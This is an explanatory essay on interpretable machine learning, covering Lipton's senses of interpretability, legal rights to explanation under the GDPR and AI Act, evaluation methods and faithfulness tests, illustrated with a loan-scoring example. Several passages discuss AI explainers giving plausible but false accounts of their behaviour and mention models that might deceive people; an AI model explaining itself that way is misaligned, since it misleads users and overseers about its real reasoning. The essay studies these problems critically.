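Suppose human players jump when they reach a pit and explain, "I jumped to avoid the pit." Suppose also that in the training levels a certain cloud always hangs above a pit, and the agent has learned to jump whenever the cloud appears. The explainer outputs "to avoid the pit" at every jump. This matches what a person would have said, so it gets the best possible score, but it is false. Removing the pit and leaving the cloud would reveal this, because the agent would still jump, but the explainer's training includes no such test.

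Collecting more human sentences would make the explanations sound more natural but no truer. Training on people's ratings of the explanations wouldn't help either, because the raters can't see that the cloud matters.

Lipton claims only that such explanations may not be faithful, however plausible they appear. Some will be true, because agents and people sometimes act on the same features of a situation. The explainer's input also comes from the agent, so it could carry information about what the agent responds to. But someone would have to check whether a given explanation is faithful, since it can sound natural either way.

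### Lipton's conclusions

Lipton first disputes the belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, concluding that it depends on which sense of "interpretable" is meant. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but one with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, which makes them less decomposable. Lipton and two colleagues had found that, on medical records, linear models could only approach a neural network's accuracy by giving up decomposability. Deep networks usually take raw inputs that mean something to people, such as pixels or words, and they learn representations that suit some post-hoc methods better.

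This refutes the general claim, but particular versions of it can still be true. The loan formula is more transparent than a large network in all three senses, and so are many of the short models that people propose for courts and hospitals.

He also concludes that anyone who claims interpretability should say which sense they mean. Researchers can demonstrate a form of transparency directly. For a post-hoc explanation, they should state what it is supposed to achieve and give evidence that it does. This demand seems modest, but it rules out many claims. For example, "our saliency maps make the classifier interpretable" fails because it doesn't state what the maps are supposed to achieve. Researchers could instead claim that the maps help engineers find mislabelled photographs faster, and test whether they do.

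Lipton also worries that insisting on transparency could do harm. A hospital might use a simple model to win doctors' trust when a complex one would save more patients. Rudin offers evidence that readable models can be just as accurate as complex ones, so she would say that this choice arises less often than people assume.

Finally, Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may, intentionally or not, produce an algorithm that gives plausible but misleading ones. He points out that people already give such explanations. Journalists and social scientists have found that crediting university admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" often conceals racial or gender discrimination. Explanation A, which cites the missed payment and leaves out the postcode, would be misleading in the same way about a bank's decision.

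### Objections and replies

Some critics think that Lipton didn't go far enough. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in "Against Interpretability" that interpretability is unclear as a unifying concept and of questionable use, according to a summary by Valerie Chen, Jeffrey Li and colleagues (2021) in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*. She would have researchers concentrate on their ultimate goals, with interpretability methods as one possible means. Grote takes a similar view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He considers a model's opacity a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that the model works on new patients or to help clinicians and machines decide well together.

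Krishnan's objection is persuasive when the goal can be tested directly. To find out whether a lender refuses women more often than equally creditworthy men, a regulator can compare refusals and repayments without explaining any decision. But Lipton's starting point was that people ask for interpretations when they can't express their goal as something to measure. They may also not know what to measure. Someone who suspects that the pneumonia model mishandles asthma can check without an explanation, but reading the model is one way to come to suspect it. The objection therefore works better against interpretability as a goal than against looking inside models.

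Chen, Li and colleagues want to replace general claims with specific diagnostics. They compare interpretability methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray helps find a broken bone and a heart monitor helps find an irregular rhythm, but neither lets the doctor "understand" a patient's health, and nobody considers that a flaw. They propose that researchers and users first agree on a narrow problem, then choose methods that might solve it, then test whether those methods work.

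In their example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs. "Debugging" is too vague to test, but the data scientist has a more specific concern, suspecting that the model detects tennis rackets by detecting the people who hold them. The problem is then whether the model relies on one object to detect another that usually appears with it, and a team can measure how well a method answers that. Before turning to interpretability methods, the team should also show that ordinary checks aren't enough.

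Valerie Chen and colleagues add that researchers should test readable models in the same way as post-hoc methods. This is stricter than Lipton's standard, which allowed researchers to show transparency directly. A formula that is short enough to read may still not help people find the fault they are looking for.

Chen, Li and colleagues propose a practical way to meet Lipton's demand for specific claims, and for engineers it is probably the best answer to his paper. It has less to offer the loan applicant. She wants to know why the bank refused her, not whether the model has a known type of fault, and she may not know enough about the model to suggest a diagnosis. Even for engineers, the approach depends on somebody suspecting the right fault, and Chen, Li and colleagues describe their map from methods to uses as incomplete.

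A different objection is that Lipton's standards are too high, because people don't meet them. We can't trace the calculations in a loan officer's brain, but we accept her reasons. Lipton agrees that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency, and he says that the processes we use to decide may differ from those we use to explain. If people are interpretable at all, it is only in the post-hoc sense.

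Lipton argues from the admissions officers that, since people's post-hoc accounts can hide discrimination, we should be careful not to build machines whose explanations do the same on a larger scale. He treats the example more as a warning about post-hoc accounts from machines than as a reason to accept them. Machines' explanations are also easier to check. A bank can rerun its model as often as it likes with one fact changed and everything else the same, but it can't do that with a loan officer, who will remember the previous application. It is therefore reasonable to expect more of machines' explanations, however we decide to treat people's.

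### The legal right to an explanation

When Lipton wrote, the European Union had just adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which some scholars read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. He asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". He thought that for people to contest a decision, the explanation would have to give them clear reasoning based on claims that could turn out false, and a way to challenge those claims and get the decision changed. He found that little published work on interpretability dealt with this.

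Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. For many such decisions, Article 22(3) also gives them the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the result. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 of the regulation's preamble. For years, it was unclear how much a company had to disclose.

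The Court of Justice of the European Union gave an answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that illustrates Lipton's question. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score showing that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that had to enforce her rights saw clear indications that this information was false.

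An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert thought the agency should also give her a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can find out whether it is accurate. It pointed out that companies could otherwise give false information, which would make the right useless.

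The Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, which would tell someone how far a change in their data would have altered the result. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision.

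The GDPR requires explanations to be intelligible and accurate, and the right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest decisions. If the bank's model decided alone, Explanation A would be unlawful because it misstates what the model applied. The reply "In income band 3 you would have got the loan" is accurate but probably also falls short by itself, because it doesn't mention the postcode, and the Court requires that people can understand which of their personal data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the system used the data.

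The Court said less about proof. It said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the score it gave CK and the result of the actual profiling. But it didn't adopt the expert's list or say that an explanation must contain enough for the recipient to verify it. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority that has the real formula could presumably notice a false explanation. In CK's case, the Vienna court could point to a mismatch because the score she received was very good, but the actual profiling had led to her being treated as not creditworthy. A false explanation that agreed with the refusal would give a court less evidence that something was wrong.

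Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, it would cover a loan officer who refuses an applicant after looking at a model's score.

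The article plainly requires explanations to be intelligible. It requires accuracy at most by implication, since a false explanation is hardly a meaningful one, and it grants a right to be told but no right to contest. The explanation need only cover the part the system played in the decision, so a bank might comply without explaining how the model arrived at the score.

It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. It includes credit scoring in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses that Article 86 refers to. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that classify the systems on that list as high-risk, along with most of the related duties, to 2 December 2027. The amendments don't mention Article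 86, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026.

A bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. It could also cite the amended Article 111. Under that article, if a high-risk system was in use before those rules took effect, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that credit scoring is on the list now. The Act's text supports both readings.

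## Doshi-Velez and Kim on when explanation is needed and how to test it

A right to an explanation is hard to enforce without an agreed method for telling good explanations from bad ones. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) cited the coming European rules as one reason researchers urgently needed such a method. Lipton had asked researchers to specify what they meant by interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered a definition and spent most of their paper on how to test for it.

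Doshi-Velez and Kim adapt a dictionary entry for "interpret" to define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". They admit that nobody has a formal definition of explanation, and hope that experiments will supply a working one. Their definition of interpretability requires explanations to be understandable but doesn't require them to be true, so explanation A, which gives the missed payment as the reason, could satisfy it.

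In 2017, researchers mostly supported claims of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared that a type of model, such as a list of if-then rules, was interpretable and then looked for the most accurate model of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that both practices rely on "you'll know it when you see it".

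Doshi-Velez and Kim think this notion has some value, since people are the right judges of whether something looks understandable, but it doesn't help anyone compare methods. One lending model might use only five facts about each applicant, while another compares each applicant with only five past customers. Counting the facts or customers doesn't show which model a loan officer would understand better, or whether a doctor with a minute to spare needs the same kind of explanation as a scientist with a week.

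### When people need an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when a problem is incomplete, meaning that nobody can write down everything a good solution has to achieve. A computer can only optimise for the goals someone has written down, and a tester can only check those goals.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Their example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's position, where engineers can calculate how large the error might be. A lender can also calculate the uncertainty in its estimate of the risk of default. If 100 of 1,000 similar customers failed to repay, the estimated risk is 10%, give or take about two percentage points, and more records would narrow the margin. But no number of records would show whether it is fair to refuse people because of where they live.

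They describe five situations in which problems are incomplete:

- **Science.** Scientists want knowledge, which nobody can define completely enough for a computer to maximise, so they ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge.
- **Safety.** Engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail.
- **Ethics.** A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to program, and a lender who protects certain groups may still overlook a bias. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, turned out to contain gender biases that nobody had intended.
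- **Mismatched objectives.** A clinical system might choose the treatment that best controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to it.
- **Trade-offs.** Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict, and people may have to decide case by case how much of one to give up for the other.

Trade-offs between goals fit the argument least well, because each goal may be fully specified. Engineers can often train several models and measure how much improving on one goal worsens results on the other. How to balance the goals is then a question of values, and explaining a single output may not help answer it.

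Doshi-Velez and Kim think some systems don't need explaining, such as software that selects advertisements, sorts post or prevents aircraft collisions. They consider an explanation unnecessary if bad results have no significant consequences, or if researchers have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that people trust it despite its imperfections.

Both exemptions depend on what people have thought to check. A badly chosen advertisement usually matters little, but software that showed well-paid jobs mostly to men could do real harm. Even if a bank had predicted defaults accurately for decades, that wouldn't show that its list of postcodes was fair.

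Doshi-Velez and Kim say that explanations can make the effects of an incomplete specification visible. Explanation B, which mentions the postcode, would do this, but explanation A would hide the problem. If the bank could specify exactly what makes a decision fair, it could check its decisions directly and would notice the postcode problem whichever explanation it received. Because it can't specify this, it needs explanations, but it also finds false ones harder to notice.

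### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose testing explanations at three levels, from realistic and expensive to artificial and cheap.

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real work with the explanations. Doctors might make diagnoses or loan officers review refusals, while researchers measure results such as how many errors these users catch. If the whole task takes too long, the experts can do part of it. Researchers should also find out how well people do with explanations written by other people. Experts' time is expensive and the experiments are hard to design, but these experiments give the strongest evidence because they test how well the system serves its purpose. This level suits systems built for a particular job, such as software that gives homework hints, which researchers can judge by how well students do in a later test.

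Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay people can take part, so researchers can recruit more participants for less money. Researchers might measure which explanations people choose or how well people predict a model's outputs. This level suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best when they have very little time.

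In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers calculate a number that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few facts it cites, instead of running experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly after experiments with people have shown that the number is a good substitute. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments with people would be unethical.

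Doshi-Velez and Kim's main rule is that researchers' claims should match their evaluation. A company that has only measured the size of its decision trees can claim that they are smaller than a competitor's, but not that doctors will understand them better, unless somebody has shown that smaller trees help doctors.

### Explanation A under the tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks for human-grounded evaluation. In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, they get an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they get an explanation, an input and an output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The two simulation tasks require people to use an explanation to work out what the model will do, and researchers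 still use them. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) includes both and credits them to Doshi-Velez and Kim.

In a forced choice, people would probably choose explanation A over B, because A cites the kind of cause that people prefer, according to Miller's survey. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe forced choice as a way to quantify whether an explanation looks right. The test doesn't involve running the model, so people could choose A even if the model ignored missed payments.

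For forward simulation, the researchers need new applicants, because A already reveals that the model refused the original one. Suppose readers of A expect the model to refuse exactly the applicants with a missed payment, and readers of B expect it to refuse exactly the applicants with a listed postcode. The result then depends on which applicants the researchers use.

| New applicant | Score and output | Prediction after reading A | Prediction after reading B |
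| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income band 1, no missed payments, listed postcode | 2 − 0 − 4 = −2, refusal | approval (wrong) | refusal (right) |
| Income band 0, two missed payments, unlisted postcode | 0 − 2 − 0 = −2, refusal | refusal (right) | approval (wrong) |

If all the test applicants were in income band 0 and had unlisted postcodes, the false explanation would do better than the true one.

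A fairer test would use every combination of income bands 0 to 3, zero to two missed payments, and a listed or unlisted postcode, which makes 24 applicants. Readers of A would predict 14 of the 24 decisions correctly, and readers of B would predict 18. But the model approves 14 of these applicants, so someone who had read neither explanation and always guessed approval would also get 14 right. Explanation A is therefore no help in this test, although without this comparison researchers might mistake its score of 58% for partial understanding. Readers of A would also be right about four applicants that readers of B would get wrong, so a test that used only those four would give A a perfect score and B zero.

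In practice, researchers have to select cases. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, chose some cases in which they expected one kind of explanation to help most, and others in which they expected no difference or expected that kind to fail. Selecting cases this way makes it easier to detect a difference in a small study, but the difference may be smaller in everyday use. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) investigates the choice of questions by comparing different sets of counterfactual questions.

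Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation shows that A is wrong without any new applicants. A reader of A would remove the missed payment to get the original applicant her loan, but the model would still refuse her. A reader of B would take the postcode off the list, and the model would approve the loan.

However, researchers now use the same name for other tasks. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* adopts a version in which people predict what the model will do with an input that someone else has changed. Nofshin and colleagues had participants say whether a score would go up or down after one change. Explanation A could pass that kind of test, since removing the missed payment raises the score from −3 to −2.

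Even the original version of the test can't detect when an explanation leaves out an important reason, though it can expose a false one. A reader of "In income band 3 you would have got the loan" would pass without learning that the postcode mattered.

The result of an application-grounded test would depend on what the bank measured. If loan officers had to find refusals that deserved another look, A would make them more likely to miss refusals caused by the postcode. If the bank counted complaints, A might do better than B. In a functionally-grounded test, A and B would score the same on the number of facts cited, but changing the cited fact and rerunning the model would distinguish them.

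Forced choice measures approval. Forward and counterfactual simulation measure how well people understand the model's behaviour, and they can expose a false explanation if the test includes cases where it leads to wrong predictions. Rerunning the model can also expose a false explanation, but doesn't show whether anyone understands the explanation. Application-grounded tests measure whether an explanation helps with a task, and Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed that even a false explanation can help.

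Asking people whether they understand is not a safe substitute for testing them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which reports a forward-simulation study, points out that an incorrect explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. Someone who believed such an explanation might feel quite sure of how the model works until their predictions turned out to be wrong.

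### Finding out which explanations suit which tasks

Testing every explanation on every task would be very expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would contain a score for how well people did that task with that method. For example, one cell might record how well a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. A computer could then look for a few hidden factors that accounted for the scores, much as film-recommendation software does with viewers and films. It would approximate each score as

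score ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

where the u's represent how much the task requires of each factor and the v's how much the method provides.

Suppose the factors turn out to be speed and detail. A short list of rules has 3 units of speed and 1 of detail, and a full table of weights has 1 of speed and 3 of detail. If people score 7 on a new task with the rules and 5 with the table, the task must require 2 units of speed and 1 of detail, because 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Researchers can then predict a score of 8 for a single highlighted fact with 4 units of speed and no detail, without running the experiment.

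Real factors wouldn't have names, so researchers would have to guess what they meant and test their guesses. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, as first guesses, that tasks may differ in whether the user wants a general pattern or the reason for one decision, which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly, how much time the user has, and how much the user already knows.

Methods may differ in their "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. An expert might treat "neurological disorder" as one chunk, while someone else would need the individual diseases. The number of chunks may matter, and so may their type, since a whole past case contains much more information than a single fact. Chunks might also be easier to use if they are organised into rules or hierarchies, or if each one always pushes the output in the same direction, as missed payments do in the loan formula. Doshi-Velez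 and Kim present these as hypotheses, which researchers could test fairly cheaply with human-grounded experiments.

Progress on the table seems to have been slow. Seven years later, Nofshin and colleagues complained that studies still compared a fixed set of methods without showing why one worked better than another, so each new task required another study. In counterfactual simulation, LIME had performed best in one study and a prototype-based method in another.

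### Making claims that can turn out to be false

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) thought that researchers still relied too much on intuition. They recommended being more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels, and making claims specific enough that an experiment could prove them wrong.

They demonstrate this with claims about neurons, the small calculating units in a neural network. Some neurons are "feature-selective", meaning they respond mainly to one feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are the foundation of how a network functions can't be tested, because "foundation" is too vague. Researchers can test whether such neurons exist, but finding them wouldn't show that they are important.

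A better claim is that switching off neurons that respond to curves will make the network less accurate. In Leavitt and Morcos's strongest version, accuracy on round objects will fall in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also state what should happen if the network relies on combinations of neurons instead.

Claims about explanations can be made more specific in the same way. "Explanation A makes the model understandable" is as vague as the claim about foundations, and could be replaced with "People who have read A will predict the model's decisions on the 24 applicants better than someone who always guesses approval." The new claim is false if people read A in the way assumed above.

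### How often researchers test explanations with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases that suggested testing with people. The team excluded 16 of these as off topic and examined the other 237. Of those, 128 had evaluated their explanations with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

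The true figure is probably higher. The team searched for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but their published list of search terms doesn't include "user study", a common name for this kind of research. A paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" or "participants" would have counted as untested. Some of the 18,254 papers also had little need to test with people, including those that used explanations to make scientific discoveries that experts could check directly. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested with people.

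They also cite Meike Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five evaluated explanations with users and one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. This review is probably a better guide to how often researchers who publish at those conferences test explanations with people.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule doesn't require a new experiment with people when a paper only improves the accuracy of an already tested type of model. The more worrying finding is therefore that 109 of the 237 relevant papers contained phrases about human testing but hadn't tested their own explanations with people. Some of these papers claimed that their method didn't need testing because it was explainable by design.

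Many of the tests that researchers did run were poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many tested systems meant for experts, such as doctors or pilots, on students. Many just asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one. Explanation A could do well on both kinds of test, since they measure approval.

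### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use computer programs to simulate the participants. Nofshin and colleagues used small decision trees to predict which kinds of explanation would help with which tasks, then tested the predictions on 156 people, who answered questions about imaginary aliens. Of 17 differences the simulation predicted, 7 held for the participants as a whole and 13 for the higher-scoring half. None of the five predictions about people working under time pressure held for the participants as a whole, but no predicted difference was reversed.

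The researchers suggest that their simulated users resemble people who work out how to use an explanation. But they selected the higher scorers after seeing the results, which makes the figure of 13 less convincing. The groups were also small, typically about ten people, so the study may have missed some real differences.

Language models allow much larger experiments. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict other models' outputs in 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. They say this doesn't replace studies with people, but can help researchers decide which ones to run.

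However, a language model may predict the outputs without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to *ConSim*, found that fairly small language models matched more than 70% of a classifier's outputs on several datasets after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the possible labels. The classifier was wrong in half the test cases, so always giving the correct label would have matched only 50% of its outputs. The language models must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

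The researchers recommend including more cases that the classifier gets wrong, because on easy cases a simulated user can succeed by knowing the subject. They didn't test larger models or ones that reason before answering. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) advise psychologists to check language models against human responses in every new application. The same advice seems sensible for studies of explanations.

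### Agentic interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim mostly had in mind explanations that someone could write down and show to many people. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a large language model should help its user understand it through conversation. In "agentic interpretability", the model keeps track of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and offers clarifications without being asked. This resembles Miller's view that a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes. Kim and colleagues compare the model to a teacher, and suggest it might teach people concepts no human has discovered, such as new chess strategies.

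Kim and colleagues accept that the approach relies on a cooperative model and may not reveal everything important about it. They also warn that even a cooperative model often can't explain its own behaviour. For high-stakes safety work, especially with models that might deceive people, they think methods that examine a model's internals may be more suitable. Researchers could also combine the two approaches by altering part of a model's internals during a conversation and checking whether its explanations fit the changes.

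These conversations are hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method, a property Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two users may have very different conversations with the same model, and *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that this makes results hard to reproduce and compare.

Kim and colleagues suggest judging the conversations by their results. Researchers could measure whether a chess player's rating improved, or whether users could predict how the model would respond to new examples. They also suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development, with real people's understanding as the eventual goal.

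Tests of prediction are especially important here, because a model that tracks its user's beliefs may also be good at finding explanations that the user will accept. If the loan applicant already suspects that her missed payment was to blame, explanation A will be easy to teach her. Kim and colleagues imagine the model setting quizzes to find gaps in the user's understanding. A quiz wouldn't reveal the gap in hers if it happened to include only applicants for whom A gives the right answer, so somebody other than the model should choose the cases for the final test.

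## Whether an explanation is true of the system

Explanation A, which gives the missed payment as the reason, is false, and anyone with the loan formula can prove it by changing one fact and recomputing the score. People can also rerun a large network, but it has too many inputs to try every combination, and nobody can read the calculation between input and output. Researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness, which rest on assumptions that sometimes fail.

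### Who can judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's reasoning process, but admit that there is no standard definition of a reasoning process or standard way to compare two of them. Plausibility is easier to measure, since researchers can ask people whether an explanation convinces them.

Their main rule is that people's opinions of an explanation should not be used to measure its faithfulness. Someone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation, and anyone else can only say whether it sounds right. The rule also excludes the common shortcut of scoring a method by how closely its highlights match the words people mark as justifying an answer. Those words show what a person would have used, but they don't show why a model made a mistake.

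Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that are supposedly interpretable by design. Many language models use attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to later calculations. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

People can still take part in tests of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg count forward simulation as one such test, because participants only predict the model's outputs and nobody has to judge whether the explanation is good.

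### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the existing tests. They don't claim the assumptions are true, and the loan model shows how each can fail.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter used this idea to test attention weights, by training networks that imitated another network's predictions but had different attention weights. But suppose the bank replaced its formula with a printed list of the formula's decisions for all 24 possible applicants. The decisions would stay the same, but only the formula subtracts 4 points for a postcode. A method that explained the two differently would be correct, yet under the model assumption it would count as unfaithful.

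According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers therefore change an input slightly, in a way that doesn't affect the output, and check whether the explanation stays the same. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to the inputs of image classifiers, and Leavitt and Morcos report that many saliency methods failed this test. Such tests are harder to apply to text because words can't vary by tiny amounts.

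A true explanation can also change suddenly between similar cases. Suppose a second loan applicant is in income band 0 but is otherwise identical to the first. She scores 0 − 1 − 4 = −5, so the model refuses her too. Taking her postcode off the list would raise her score only to −1, which is still a refusal. Explanation B, that the applicant was refused because of her postcode, is therefore true of the first applicant but not the second. This test would penalise a method for correctly explaining the two refusals differently.

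The linearity assumption is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. This holds for the loan score, where a listed postcode subtracts 4 points whatever the applicant earns, but not for a network that has learned that "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

### Removing the features that supposedly matter

If an explanation names the features that produced an output, removing them should change the output, and keeping only those features should preserve it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two measures of this kind, which Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed:

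comprehensiveness = r(whole input) − r(input without the cited features)

sufficiency = r(whole input) − r(cited features alone)

Here r is the model's support for its output. DeYoung and colleagues use a probability for r, but for a loan refusal we can use −S, which makes r 3 for the original applicant. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. Suppose we "remove" a fact by setting income to band 0, missed payments to none, or the postcode to unlisted.

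| Cited feature | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payment (A) | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Postcode (B) | 3 − (−1) = 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

Both measures correctly favour B, but comprehensiveness depends on what the tester puts in place of the removed fact. Suppose a third explanation cites the applicant's low income. If the tester replaces her income with band 0, the refusal becomes firmer, so comprehensiveness is 3 − 5 = −2 and low income seems to have had nothing to do with the refusal. If the tester uses band 3 instead, comprehensiveness is 3 − (−1) = 4, and her income matters as much as her postcode.

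Removing part of a photograph or a sentence may also leave an input unlike anything in the network's training data, and the output may change simply because the input is strange. Sara Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the network on inputs with the features removed, but the retrained network is a different model from the one that needed explaining.

Removal also misses a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same result. For example, a bank might refuse anyone with a listed postcode or a listed employer. If an applicant had both, removing either one alone would not change the refusal, so someone using this test would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

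*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) adds that some of these tests work much like the methods they evaluate. LIME, for example, also removes parts of the input, so a good score on a removal test may only show that the two procedures are alike.

### Randomising the model's weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change any explanation of what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this on Inception v3, a trained image classifier. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, from the output back towards the input, and drew new saliency maps as they went.

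Maps made by GradCAM and by Simonyan and colleagues' original method changed substantially. Maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, stayed the same even when nothing the network had learned remained.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on small pictures of digits and clothes and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. The networks reproduced over 95% of them but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided BackProp's maps changed somewhat, but still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers also tested Guided BackProp on a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays. For the X-ray they show, the map looked virtually the same whether the network was trained or random.

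They compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using any model, and the two looked strikingly similar. To a viewer, the outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the label "bird", whether or not the network used it. With another method, integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation. The correlation between the old and new values fell to about zero almost immediately, but anyone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

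*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods respond to randomisation if they leave the gradients unmodified, which Guided BackProp does not do. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of such a check depends on the task. In its experiment, one network learned to name the digit in pictures that contained both a digit and a shape, and another learned to name the shape. Guided BackProp passed because its maps highlighted the correct object for each network and looked different from those of a random network.

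Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed, although a map that stays the same after the network loses all its training can't explain what the network learned. Passing is also weak evidence for a method. A meaningless pattern computed from the weights would pass, because it would change whenever the weights did.

### When methods and metrics disagree

Another way to look for unfaithful explanations is to run two methods on the same output and see whether they agree, though two methods can disagree and both be right. For example, one method might compare a loan applicant with someone in the bottom income band, one below hers, and give her income a contribution of +2 to her score. Another might compare her with someone in the top band, two above hers, and give it a contribution of −4.

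Metrics for faithfulness also disagree with each other. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two of them to natural-language explanations from four language models. On a set of common-sense questions, the two metrics disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. The rate ranged from 36% for one model to 54% for another.

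Shanklin and colleagues think that such metrics often measure different things, so calculating them more precisely won't make their results agree. They analysed eight metrics for feature attributions and highlighted words, and found that these differ in which input changes they cover, which model responses they score favourably, and how they combine the results. Highlighted words might mean that the output depends on those words, or that those words would have been enough to produce it. Either claim can be true without the other, so they argue that the right metric depends on what the explanation is for.

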